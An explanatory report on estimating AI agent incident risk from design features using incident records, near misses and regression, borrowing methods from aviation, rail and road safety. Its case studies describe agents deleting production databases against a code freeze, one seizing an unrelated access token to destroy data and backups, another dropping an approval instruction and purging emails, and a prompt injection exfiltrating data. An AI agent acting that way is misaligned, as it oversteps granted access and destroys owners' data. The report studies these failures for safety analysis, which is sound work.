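# Estimating incident risk from the design of AI agents with incident data and regression

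## The question, the terms and the five premises

An AI agent is an AI model, together with the software around it, that uses tools to pursue a task over several steps. Agents write code, make purchases and edit company records, and some of their mistakes have been expensive. People who build or approve agents want to know which design choices make such mistakes rarer. One way to find out is to collect records of past incidents and near misses, then fit a regression, a statistical model that relates the number of events to the design of each agent. An incident is an event in which an agent's action or failure led to harm, and a near miss is an event that could have led to harm but did not. Safety researchers have long used this method for roads, aircraft and nuclear plants, but it is new for agents, and the records are poor.

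Suppose a company's coding agent can change the live database that holds its customers' orders. The company must decide whether the agent needs a person's approval before each change, which would slow the agent down. In a year of incident reports from the company's own teams, those that ran the agent with approval reported fewer incidents than those that ran it without. This may be enough to justify requiring approval, but only if several other things are true.

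*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes three cases in which an agent deleted a company's production (live) database. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted an application's production database during a declared code freeze. In February 2026, an agent migrating infrastructure for DataTalks.Club ran a command that destroyed the production database and its automated snapshots. In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS, a software company, ran into a credential problem in a test environment, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held both the production database and its backups. The instructions the agents had received did not prevent any of these deletions. All three owners recovered their data through systems the agents could not reach: the platform's rollback, a snapshot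 that Amazon's support staff held internally, and the hosting provider's own backups.

The call that deleted PocketOS's volume required no confirmation, according to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*. The token also had far broader permissions than its purpose required, and the backups were on the same volume as the data. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds, so a person watching a log could have done little. Approval, a narrower token or separate backups might each have spared the company, but one incident is not enough to rank them.

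### What a builder can choose

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, which is the software that feeds the model its inputs, runs its tool calls and passes back the results. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 products and counted a system as an agent only if it could reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, had write access to a computer and could choose its tools. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to finish.

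A design feature is a property of the agent that its builder or deployer chooses. The main ones are:

- the model version
- the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places in front of every use
- the scaffold
- permissions: the tools, credentials and data within the agent's reach
- approval steps, where the agent stops until a person agrees
- memory: what the agent keeps from earlier steps or sessions, and how it condenses it
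- the number of agents, since several can divide the work or check each other
- monitoring: logs, alerts, a person who watches, a way to stop a run

The choice of model alone can greatly affect incident risk. Kaya and colleagues gave six small models the same database tasks and permissions, and permanent loss of protected data ranged from 3.0% of trials with one model to 16.8% with another. The loss rate varied as much across models as it did across database engines.

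Outsiders often cannot find out which features a product has. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information on each product and found nothing public for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Missing information was more common for safety, where they found nothing public for 135 of 240 fields.

Even a recorded feature may mean less than its label suggests. For example, agents with an "approval step" differ in when they require approval. In the index, three command-line agents ask for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands, while four browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. On HubSpot's Breeze platform, approval is the default, but agents that start automatically, such as after a change in the data, can work without it.

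Features also interact. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) includes the case of OpenClaw, an agent that purged the emails of Meta Superintelligence's safety director. She had told it to wait for approval, and by her account the agent lost that instruction when it summarized its conversation history. An incident report could truthfully list this agent as having an approval step, but that step was only a sentence in its memory, which is much weaker than a scaffold that blocks the deletion until a person clicks a button.

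The opposite label, "approvals disabled", also loses information. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had turned off per-command approval because the confirmations interrupted their work. Their environments held credentials for production databases, and two of their agents then issued commands to drop production tables. These were scratch tables that the developers had just created and meant to rebuild, so nobody lost data and the organization did not treat either command as a security incident. The danger came from combining disabled approvals with production access, and a yes/no column for approval doesn't record that combination.

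### From one incident to its causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes three categories of possible causes for investigators to consider after an incident. System factors come from the agent's development and stay the same across uses. They include training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffold. Contextual factors are specific to a deployment, such as an unclear task, a broken or overly powerful tool, or a web page containing malicious text. Cognitive errors are observable failures in the agent's behaviour. The agent may overlook an input (observation), misinterpret it (understanding), choose a bad course of action (decision-making) or carry out a plan badly (action execution). Ezell and colleagues stress that these labels describe observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind. The cognitive error is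 the most immediate cause of the harm, and system and contextual factors explain why the error occurred.

Suppose the company's agent empties the orders table while cleaning up test data. An investigator might find three problems that call for different fixes: the agent mistook the live database for the test copy (a failure of understanding), the two databases had nearly identical names and the same credential gave access to both (context), and the scaffold passed destructive commands through without checking them (system).

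The categories do not fully match the builder's list of choices. The system prompt and the scaffold are system factors, but excessive permissions are a contextual factor, listed under tools, and approval steps have no entry of their own. Ezell and colleagues concede that the distinction between system and contextual factors can be unclear, and advise putting a factor wherever it best helps to find a remedy. That advice is sensible for an investigator, but it makes causes harder to count across hundreds of reports, because two investigators can classify the same fact differently.

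The idea of a chain of causes behind an operator's mistake comes from older safety fields, and Ezell and colleagues cite aviation's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) as an example. *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Shappell and Wiegmann, 2000) builds on James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when failures at several levels line up like holes in slices of cheese. Reason's theory did not specify what the holes were, so Shappell and Wiegmann identified them from more than 300 naval aviation accidents. HFACS has four levels: the unsafe acts of the crew, preconditions such as fatigue or poor communication, unsafe supervision, and organizational influences such as budget cuts. One of their examples is an airliner that crashed in the Florida Everglades in 1972. "Pilot error" would be a true but not very useful description of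 that crash, because it leaves out that the crew were busy with a burnt-out indicator light, the altitude hold had disengaged by accident, and nobody was watching the altitude.

Ezell and colleagues describe the possible causes listed by their framework as hypotheses. To test them, an investigator needs activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the tools. The logs should cover the inputs and outputs of every component, with timestamps. Details of a tool's version, state and errors help identify contextual factors. The model's reasoning traces can help identify factors in all three categories, although a trace does not always match the reasoning that produced the action. Much of this material disappears quickly. In 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, so a company with a year of incident reports may have no logs for most of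 them.

Ezell and colleagues tried the framework on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract confidential data. From public information, they could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's requests or had identified them and complied anyway. The general-purpose public databases lack the logs and system details needed to answer such questions. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), with 487 records, is meant to capture more agent-specific information.

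### From causes to rates

An investigation can establish, with varying certainty, that a missing check contributed to one deletion, but not how often agents without the check delete anything, because incident files leave out the runs where nothing went wrong. HFACS has the same limit. Shappell and Wiegmann cite estimates that human error contributed to 70 to 80 percent of aviation accidents, but we can't calculate from that figure how many flights with tired crews landed safely.

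Epidemiologists, who study disease in populations, faced this problem long ago. According to *Lesson 1* of a course from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the hallmark of an analytic study is an appropriate comparison group. The investigator's account of one deletion suggests the hypothesis that approval would have prevented it. Regression can test whether agents with approval delete less over many runs than agents without it. Evidence from such comparisons is scarce. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) could draw only on incident reports and accounts from individual organizations, with no controlled comparison, for isolating agents, defending them against injected instructions and checking their work independently.

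Exposure is the amount of activity in which an incident could have happened, measured in runs, tool calls, hours or miles. Epidemiology texts such as *measures of association* also use "exposure" to mean the suspected cause, for instance a food or an occupation. The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure. The rate ratio is the incident rate with a design feature divided by the rate without it, so a value below 1 means a lower incident rate with the feature.

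Say the company's teams made 40,000 runs without approval and had 12 incidents, and made 20,000 runs with approval and had 4. The bare counts suggest that approval cuts incidents by two thirds. The rates give a more modest picture:

- without approval: 12 / 40,000 = 3 incidents per 10,000 runs
- with approval: 4 / 20,000 = 2 incidents per 10,000 runs
- rate ratio: 2 / 3 = 0.67

That is a third fewer incidents per run, or one fewer in every 10,000 runs.

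Many regressions produce an odds ratio instead. The odds of an incident are the number of runs with an incident divided by the number without one, and the odds ratio is the odds with the feature divided by the odds without it. If no run had more than one incident, the company's odds are 4 to 19,996 with approval and 12 to 39,988 without, which again gives a ratio of 0.67. The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio here because incidents are rare. If 20% of runs with approval and 30% of runs without it had an incident, the risk ratio would still be 0.67, but the odds ratio would be (0.20/0.80) / (0.30/0.70), or about 0.58. A reader who mistook this for a risk ratio would think approval was more effective than it was. This mistake is easy to make with tests designed to provoke failures, where failure rates can exceed 10%.

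When there is only one feature and the records are clean, this division is nearly the whole analysis. A regression extends it to several features at once. For example, it can estimate a rate ratio for approval while holding the model version and permissions fixed.

### The five premises

The company's figure of 0.67 means that teams that used approval had a third fewer incidents per run last year. To predict from this that requiring approval will lower its incidents, the company has to rely on five premises.

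1. *Comparable events.* The teams recorded the same kinds of event in the same way. If the teams without approval wrote up every scare and the teams with approval wrote up only real losses, the ratio measures their paperwork.
2. *Known exposure.* Someone counted the runs behind each number of incidents. With only the 12 and the 4 in hand, the company cannot tell a safer design from one that its teams used less.
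3. *Like-for-like comparison.* Apart from approval, the agents and their work were alike in whatever else affects incidents. If the teams with approval also had easier tasks or narrower permissions, the ratio credits approval with an effect that belongs to those.
4. *Enough events.* The incidents are numerous enough for the ratio to stand out from chance. One incident fewer among the teams with approval would have made it 0.5, and one more would have made it 0.83.
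5. *Carry-over to the new system.* What held for last year's agents holds for the one the company is about to deploy. If the new model makes different mistakes, or its reviewers face ten times as many requests, the old ratio may be no guide, and the same worry applies with more force to error rates borrowed from human crews.

Another year of reports of the same sort would help with the number of events and leave the other four premises where they were.

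## What counts as an incident or a near miss

Comparing the company's 12 incidents without approval with its 4 incidents with approval makes sense only if all 16 reports describe the same sort of event, which is unlikely without a written definition.

*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), published by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems directly or indirectly causes harm. The harm can be injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of human rights or certain legal rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Financial loss to an organization counts as harm to property, so a deleted orders table qualifies. The OECD's term "AI hazard" covers any event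 or circumstance that might plausibly turn into an incident, and this includes near misses. *Name it to tame it*, a summary on the OECD's website, lists further dimensions of harm, such as scale and reversibility, but the definition of an ordinary incident sets no minimum for any of them.

Other writers define these terms differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) defines an incident as an event that caused harm or could have caused it, which includes near misses. It uses "hazard" only for a condition of the system that comes before any event, and reports that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting* (van der Schaaf and Kanse, 2004), from the older literature on industrial safety, also counts both accidents and near misses as incidents. An analyst who merged an OECD-style list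 with one of these broader lists would count a blocked deletion as an incident only if it came from the broader list.

### Hard cases

Suppose the company's agent issues a command to delete the orders table and the scaffold blocks it. The OECD would class this as a hazard because no harm followed, but Wei and Heim would class it as an incident. Whether it was a near miss depends on what we imagine going differently. If the block never fails, the command could not have done damage. But if the company might run the same agent without the block next week, the command is useful evidence of how often the agent makes this mistake.

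The blocked command also creates a problem for the company's comparison, because only the teams with approval have a reviewer who can refuse it. When the reviewer refuses, the company logs a near miss. On the other teams, the same command runs. If it destroys something needed, it is an incident, but if it hits a table that nobody needed, probably nobody records it. Teams with an approval step can therefore log more near misses even if their agents issue the same commands. The company would do better to count every destructive command issued, whether or not anything stopped it.

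Suppose a researcher shows that hidden text on a web page can make the agent email out customer records. This is a hazard under the OECD's definition, because "circumstance" covers a lasting weakness as well as an event. Wei and Heim would call it an "issue" rather than an incident. It should not go into the count used in a regression, because it did not happen in one of the company's runs, and ten researchers would find more weaknesses than one in the same agent. The weakness belongs instead among the agent's properties that might explain its incidents.

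A user might also ask the agent to update a customer's address, notice that it has changed the wrong customer's address, and correct the mistake in ten seconds without telling anyone. This is an incident if a parcel was misdirected in the meantime, and a near miss otherwise. The case is easy to classify, but nobody will have reported it. A company that keeps full logs could search them for edits that someone quickly reversed.

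People who agree that something was an incident may still disagree about how many incidents it was. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes an agent on the app-building platform Lovable that wrote an authentication check with its logic inverted, so the check admitted the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications shipped with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. This could count as one incident, as one incident per application, or as one incident plus a hazard in each of the other applications. The OECD's phrase "series of events" allows the first count without ruling out the others. For a rate per run, the simplest rule is to count the runs that led to harm and record the size of the harm separately.

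### The case for near misses

Sixteen incidents in a year is very little to learn from, but near misses are far more common. *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002) traces the argument for studying them to H. W. Heinrich, who published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. Heinrich estimated that of every 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and 1 causes a disabling injury. Frank Bird later analysed 1,753,498 accident reports from 297 companies and found 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 events with no visible damage for each serious injury. West German records suggested some 70,000 near accidents for every death.

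Large numbers of near misses are only useful if we can learn about accidents from them. Heinrich claimed that the two have the same causes, which later writers called the common cause hypothesis. If he was right, a design feature that removes a cause of near misses also removes a cause of accidents. His evidence was a set of 50,000 accidents in which the mix of causes looked much the same whether the result was a major injury, a minor injury or none. This evidence was weak because Heinrich allowed only one cause per accident, seems to have assigned all the causes himself, and did not check whether anyone else would have assigned the same ones.

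The nuclear industry has had very few reactor accidents to count, so it has a stronger reason to study near misses. In its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes events that plants have reported, such as a safety pump that failed to start, and uses a risk model of the plant to calculate the chance that core damage would have followed. An event counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million. This is a large improvement on the triangle, because the analyst gives each event its own probability instead of assuming that one in 330 turns out badly. An analyst doing the same for agents would check, after each blocked or harmless deletion, whether the credential reached live data and whether a separate backup existed. The analyst would then give almost no weight to a deletion in an isolated test environment and a great deal to one like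 PocketOS's, where the backups were on the same volume.

### Do near misses share causes with accidents?

The best-known criticism of the hypothesis is in the 1980 edition of Heinrich's own book, where Heinrich, Dan Petersen and Nestor Roos argued that severe and minor injuries have different causes. Electricity accounted for 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of lesser injuries. Handling materials accounted for 25% of temporary disabilities but only 6% of the most severe group. They also pointed out that over 40 years, accidents had become much less frequent but severe injuries had not fallen by as much.

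Wright replies that these critics confuse ratios with causes. At a railway level crossing, a collision may happen because a driver tried to beat the train or because the warning lights failed. The number of deaths depends on other things, such as the train's speed and how many passengers it carries. The ratio of deaths to collisions can therefore vary from one crossing to the next even if the causes stay the same. She argues that testing the hypothesis requires comparing the causes of events at different levels of severity.

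Wright did this with 240 events at one British railway company: 17 with a death or injury, 25 with damage and 198 near misses. She assigned them 750 causal codes from a list of 21 factors, then tested whether each factor made up the same share of codes in all three groups. The shares differed significantly for only three factors: knowledge-based errors, training and procedures. She calls this qualified support for the hypothesis.

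I would put more weight on "qualified".

With only 17 injury events, a real difference could easily go undetected, and Wright's correction for running many tests made detection harder still. Without the correction, two of the four broad groups of factors would also have differed at the usual 5% level. The events also came from different sources. Injury events averaged 4.6 codes each and near misses 2.9, perhaps because investigators look more closely after somebody is hurt. Wright compared shares instead of totals to account for this, but shares are still misleading if a closer investigation is more likely to find a cause such as poor training.

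Later tests have also supported the common cause hypothesis. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) found the same patterns of causes in accidents and near misses when trains passed a stop signal on Dutch railways. *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses* (Thoroman, Salmon and Goode, 2020) restates the hypothesis in terms of networks of factors, which suits agents better because their design features interact. But even if accidents and near misses share causes, studying near misses may not improve safety. Woodier's doctoral thesis on near misses in healthcare found limited evidence that learning from them had improved safety in any industry. It also found that people often assumed the benefit because of the hypothesis.

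Andrew Hale, a safety researcher whose objections Wright discusses, accepts that some causes overlap but doubts that near misses in general resemble serious accidents. At a Dutch chemical plant, he found that almost all the injuries that kept people off work came from things like walking around and using the stairs. Counting those injuries would tell the plant little about the risk of a chemical release. Hale proposes a separate triangle for each type of event, containing only near misses that could have become serious. For the company, this means leaving misspelt commit messages out of a study of database deletions. Someone still has to judge which near misses qualify, which is hard. Staff who used the railway's reporting scheme were asked to rate the potential consequences of what they reported, and they rated a third of the events as potentially fatal.

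Road safety researchers have gone furthest in using near misses statistically. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) used data from the 100-Car study, which recorded people's everyday driving with instruments in their own vehicles. Factors that were frequent in crashes were generally frequent in near-crashes too. Combining the two gave more precise estimates but consistently understated how much a factor raised the risk. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* supports using near-crashes this way, especially those of high and moderate severity, which fits Hale's view. Severity is difficult to judge, however, because a near-crash has no impact to measure (*Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity*, 2024).

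### From near misses to incidents

Wright's reply to the critics rescues the idea of shared causes, but someone evaluating a design feature needs more than that. They need to know that when near misses fall, incidents fall in proportion. The relation between the two is:

incidents = near misses × chance that a near miss ends in harm

"Near misses" here has to include the events that did go on to cause harm, since otherwise the chance would be zero by definition.

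Suppose the company adds a second agent that checks the first one's commands. Over the same number of runs, near misses fall from 1,000 to 500. But the developers now trust the checker and stop reading the logs, and the mistakes that get past it are the plausible-looking ones. The chance that a near miss ends in harm rises from 1% to 3%:

- before: 1,000 × 1% = 10 incidents
- after: 500 × 3% = 15 incidents

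The rate ratio is 0.5 for near misses and 1.5 for incidents. A company that counted only near misses would conclude that the change had helped, when it had raised the incident rate by half. The rate ratio for incidents equals the rate ratio for near misses multiplied by the ratio of the chance of harm after the change to the chance before it, here 0.5 × 3. A change that halves near misses therefore reduces incidents only if the chance of harm less than doubles.

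According to figures in the 1980 edition of Heinrich's book, the frequency of accidents fell by 80% over 40 years, while the rate of deaths and permanent total disabilities fell by 67%. Accidents fell to a fifth of their earlier level and these outcomes to a third, so the second factor, the chance that an accident ended in one of these outcomes, rose by about two thirds. Safety still improved a great deal, but less than the accident count suggested.

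Some design features affect only whether an error causes harm. Moving backups to a separate system doesn't stop an agent from deleting a database, so a study of near misses would show no benefit, although the change might prevent most permanent losses. Near misses are a good substitute for incidents when a feature affects the agent's errors but not what happens after them. Approval is harder to classify because it catches errors after the agent has made them and may also change how carefully people watch.

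The alternative is to estimate the chance of harm directly. *Crashes and crash‐surrogate events* uses logistic regression, among other methods, to model the ratio of crashes to near-crashes as a function of the driving context and the event. The predicted number of crashes matched the observed number reasonably well, but the data included only 13 crashes and 38 near-crashes, so the study demonstrates the method more than it provides a reliable result.

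### Detection bias

A near miss enters the data only if a person or a monitor notices it. Suppose two systems each make 100 errors over the same number of runs, and monitors catch 80 errors in the first system and 20 in the second. The first system then has four times as many recorded near misses and looks riskier, although both make errors at the same rate.

This is detection bias, and it is a particular problem here because monitoring is one of the design features the company wants to evaluate. Suppose the better monitor also cut the true number of errors to 50 and still caught 80% of them. The company would record 40 errors with the better monitor and 20 with the weaker one, so the safer system would look twice as dangerous. Requiring approval has a similar effect, because a person who reads every command will notice errors that would otherwise be missed.

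Harm is harder to overlook than a near miss, so this bias usually affects incident counts less, but it still affects them. Wang and colleagues give the example of an A$440,000 report that Deloitte wrote for an Australian government department. The report contained fabricated references, which an academic outside the firm spotted only after publication.

One remedy is to ignore the live monitors and apply a single detector to the logs of both systems afterwards. Another is to estimate how many errors each monitor misses. If a monitor flags 80 errors and an independent audit of the same runs finds 50, including 40 that the monitor flagged, then the monitor caught 80% of the errors the audit found, and the estimated total is about 100. This calculation assumes that errors the monitor misses are no harder for the audit to find than the ones it catches. They are often harder to find, in which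 case the true total is higher.

### A taxonomy of 695 agent incidents

Wang and colleagues' taxonomy is the largest attempt so far to sort agent incidents by how they went wrong. They began with 3,754 records from two public repositories, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database. They searched for agents by product name, the repositories' "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They then excluded 255, of which 135 did not involve an agent by their definition, 52 involved no actual failure or harm, and 68 involved a failure that did not arise between the agent and the people who used or encountered it. The remaining 695 are therefore incidents in roughly the OECD's sense, with near misses left out.

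Wang and colleagues also checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the collection. If that share holds for all 2,775 such records, the search missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of those it should have found.

The collection uses a broad definition of an agent. It includes Bing's chatbot declaring its love for a journalist, an Alexa speaker playing music at 2 am and a fatal crash with Tesla's Autopilot engaged. Many of these systems would not count as agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index. Someone studying coding agents could use only part of the collection.

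Two researchers described what went wrong in 200 of the incidents, grouped the descriptions, and revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds. They ended with 12 failure modes, and an incident can have several. The most common was boundary violation, in which the agent did more than the user had asked (261 incidents). They also coded each incident's autonomy as low if the user was involved in each of the agent's contributions (453 incidents) and high if the agent took the lead (242 incidents).

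All 12 modes appeared at both levels of autonomy. Wang and colleagues conclude that lowering autonomy changes the form of a failure but does not remove it. For instance, an agent with little autonomy gives a wrong answer that someone can challenge, while one with more autonomy has already acted on it. This finding is weaker than it may sound, because a mode needs only one case at each level to appear at both. High-autonomy agents accounted for 54 of the 60 incidents in which nobody had time to intervene, but only 5 of the 54 that involved unhealthy dependency. Wang and colleagues rightly draw no conclusions about risk from these counts, which lack a denominator and depend on what journalists chose to report. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so differences between the levels may partly be differences between older and newer systems.

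The repositories leave out much of what a regression on design would need. Neither records the agent's level of autonomy, how many actions separated the last human input from the harm, whether there was a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the outcome, or who bore it. The source reports rarely include these details either, which is why Wang and colleagues used only two levels of autonomy. They count an agent as "high" whether its user approves a plan in advance or sees only a summary afterwards, although the company is asking about that difference.

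### What coding errors do to the estimate

The person or program that codes each report, turning it into entries in a table, will make mistakes. Researchers usually have two people code the same reports independently and measure how much they agree. In a trial for Wright's study, two coders agreed on 29 of 37 codes, or 78.4%.

 

Two coders can agree by chance, so many studies report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when the coders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. In Wang and colleagues' check on 139 incidents, kappa was 0.95 for autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the failure modes. These are good figures, but they show only that two people read the same news story the same way, and both will be wrong if the story was wrong about how the agent was set up.

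The effect of a coding error depends on which column it is in. Take the design column first. Suppose ten companies with the same record as ours pool their data, giving 40 incidents in 200,000 runs with approval and 120 in 400,000 runs without it. The true rate ratio is still 0.67. Now suppose that coders get the approval status wrong in one incident report out of five:

- coded as with approval: 32 + 24 = 56 incidents, or 2.8 per 10,000 runs
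- coded as without approval: 96 + 8 = 104 incidents, or 2.6 per 10,000 runs
- rate ratio: 1.08

The estimate no longer shows a benefit from approval. Random errors of this kind pull a ratio towards 1, as textbooks often say, if the same errors also affect the run counts. With one run in five also mislabelled, the ratio would be 0.81. But companies often take run counts from accurate software logs and design details from inaccurate written reports. The ratio can then rise above 1, so that approval wrongly appears to increase risk.

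In the outcome column, false alarms distort the ratio much more than missed incidents do, because harmless runs vastly outnumber harmful ones. If coders miss half of the incidents both with and without approval, the ratio stays at 0.67, though the company has fewer events to work with. Now suppose the company has a language model read the logs of all 60,000 runs, and it finds all 16 incidents but also flags one harmless run in a thousand. That adds about 20 false incidents with approval and 40 without, so the totals become 24 and 52. The ratio rises to 0.92, which hides most of the effect of approval.

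Errors that depend on the design are worse still, because they can push the ratio in either direction. For example, a log from a run with approval may contain a reviewer's note that the command would have wiped the orders table. A language model will find that near miss more easily than one in a log with no comments, which is detection bias again. Removing reviewers' notes and any mention of approval before coding reduces this bias, for human coders as well as models. Agreement between two language models is weaker evidence that the coding is correct than agreement between two people who work separately, because models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

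False alarms are easy to correct when events are rare. The language model in the example flagged 76 runs, and a person could read all of them in a day or two. To find out what the model missed, the company would also need people to read a very large random sample of the runs it did not flag, because there are so few incidents among the 60,000 runs.

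## Exposure and selective reporting

A company can define incidents carefully, code every report correctly and still misread the total, because the number of reports depends on three things at once:

expected reports = exposure × incident rate × reporting chance

The reporting chance is the share of incidents that end up in the records. Suppose the agents in one industry make a million runs in a year, one run in 10,000 causes an incident, and 10% of incidents reach a public database. The database gains 10 records. The next year the agents make twice as many runs, and journalists have become interested, so 30% of incidents reach the database. It gains 2,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 30% = 60 records, six times as many, although each run is as likely to cause an incident as before.

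Selective reporting can also distort a comparison between two designs. The company counted its runs, so it could adjust for exposure, and it got a rate ratio of 0.67 for approval. But it only counted the incidents that somebody wrote up. If the teams with approval wrote up 90% of their incidents and the other teams 60%, the true incident counts are about 4.4 and 20, and the true rate ratio is 0.44. If the percentages are reversed, the true ratio is 1.0 and approval had no effect. The 16 reports are equally consistent with both cases, so the company needs other evidence of how many incidents went unreported.

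### Press reports and compulsory reports

Researchers can rarely check a public database against a complete record, but California has one for self-driving cars. State law requires every company that tests them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and its autonomous miles each year. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared these collision reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies mostly on press reports.

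Each month, the database had between 0 and 4 self-driving incidents and California had up to 22 collisions. Over 85 months the correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. (The stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74 months, so either the dates or the month count must be wrong.) Late reporting doesn't explain the weak match, because shifting one series by up to six months in either direction raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

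Abraham and colleagues also applied the same rules to both series to sort each month into a phase, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion". The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance (kappa = 0.062). The phase in the press series is therefore almost no help in predicting the phase in the compulsory reports.

Selective reporting is probably only one reason for the mismatch. The database's series seems to include Tesla incidents, where a human driver was supervising, and a few incidents outside California. With so few incidents a month, chance would also keep the correlation low. Still, anyone who used the press-based series to judge whether self-driving cars in California were becoming more dangerous would have been badly misled.

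Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database was roughly flat, while incidents per million autonomous miles fell. Abraham and colleagues infer that growth in driving, not growth in risk, accounts for the incidents. The reasoning is sound, but the evidence for the fall is weak. Its p-value was 0.274, so random variation could easily have produced a trend of that size. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, provide better evidence that crashes rise with mileage. They found a correlation of 0.73 between the miles that companies drove autonomously each month and the accidents those companies reported.

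### The Agent Incident Registry

No equivalent of California's record exists for the agents in this report's examples, so analysts have to work with catalogues. *The Agent Incident Registry* is the most relevant. Its curators searched for events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026 in 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, academic demonstrations, press reports and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. Each record needed a working link and a quotation that established the event. One curator assigned the labels and a second person, who could see them, checked them all, so the registry has no measure of independent agreement.

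The curators recorded how each event became public. The full catalogue has 110 attacks or attempted attacks in the wild and 92 safety failures, in which an agent went wrong without an attacker. The other 285 records are 199 responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities and 86 demonstrations by researchers. Real harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of attacks and safety failures, but in only 5 of the 285 disclosures and demonstrations.

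The main analysis covers the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Harm occurred in 81 of them, or 24%. This share is not the chance that an agent causes harm, and it depends heavily on who publishes. Excluding the largest single source, an independent security researcher's website, raises it to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

The curators also labelled how much autonomy the agent exercised in each event. The share of records with harm rises from 8% for both assistants and agents with an approval step to 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. The breakdown by type of disclosure suggests an explanation for this rise other than the approval steps. In the table, "field records" are the attacks in the wild and the safety failures.

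| Autonomy | Records | Records with harm | Field records | Harm in field records | Harm in disclosures and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Approval step | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 40 (24%) | 52 (31%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 32 (54%) | 33 (56%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

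The share of records with harm is close to the share of field records in every row, because most field records involve harm whatever the level of autonomy and almost no demonstrations do. Assistants have a low share of records with harm because security researchers have published many demonstrations against them. If researchers published fewer, that share would rise even if assistants caused no more harm.

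Standardization can adjust for this by estimating what share of each group would involve harm if every group had the same mix of disclosure types. In the full catalogue the standardized shares are 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, so the steep rise disappears. The curators warn against reading much into these numbers either, because the standard mix itself reflects what people chose to disclose and the groups with an approval step contain only one or two field records of each type.

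The same calculation on the 336 records in the table gives 23%, 28%, 22% and 32%, but it is fragile. The 28% for agents with an approval step depends on one attack in the wild and one safety failure, both of which caused harm. If the attack had failed, the figure would have been 11%.

Like the general repositories, the registry lacks most of the design details that a regression needs. The sources don't show how the agent's safeguards performed in 390 of the 487 records, and the field for tool access is "unknown" in every record. Safeguards that work rarely make the news, so failed safeguards would be overrepresented even if every field were complete. The curators disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells agent-security products, but they explicitly decline to present the rise from 8% to 54% as a finding about risk.

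### What aviation learned about voluntary reports

The curators cite NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a precedent for their caution. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others have used it to report situations in which they thought safety was compromised. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system and offers limited immunity from enforcement to people who report within ten days. The immunity encourages reporting, but it also affects which events people report, since someone who may have broken a rule has an extra reason to file.

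The FAA lists other reasons why the reports cover only a portion of similar events. Some people don't know about the system, some groups are more motivated to report than others, and people may not bother if an event seemed minor. It therefore advises against using the reports to determine distributions or trends, but considers them potentially very effective for identifying hazards and precursors of accidents. Business Jet Traveler's *Nothing Mysterious About This Drone Report* relays a similar warning from NASA about a set of 50 drone reports. The warning also applies to a company's internal incident channel. If one manager thanks people for reports and another asks them to explain themselves, the first manager's agents will appear to cause more incidents.

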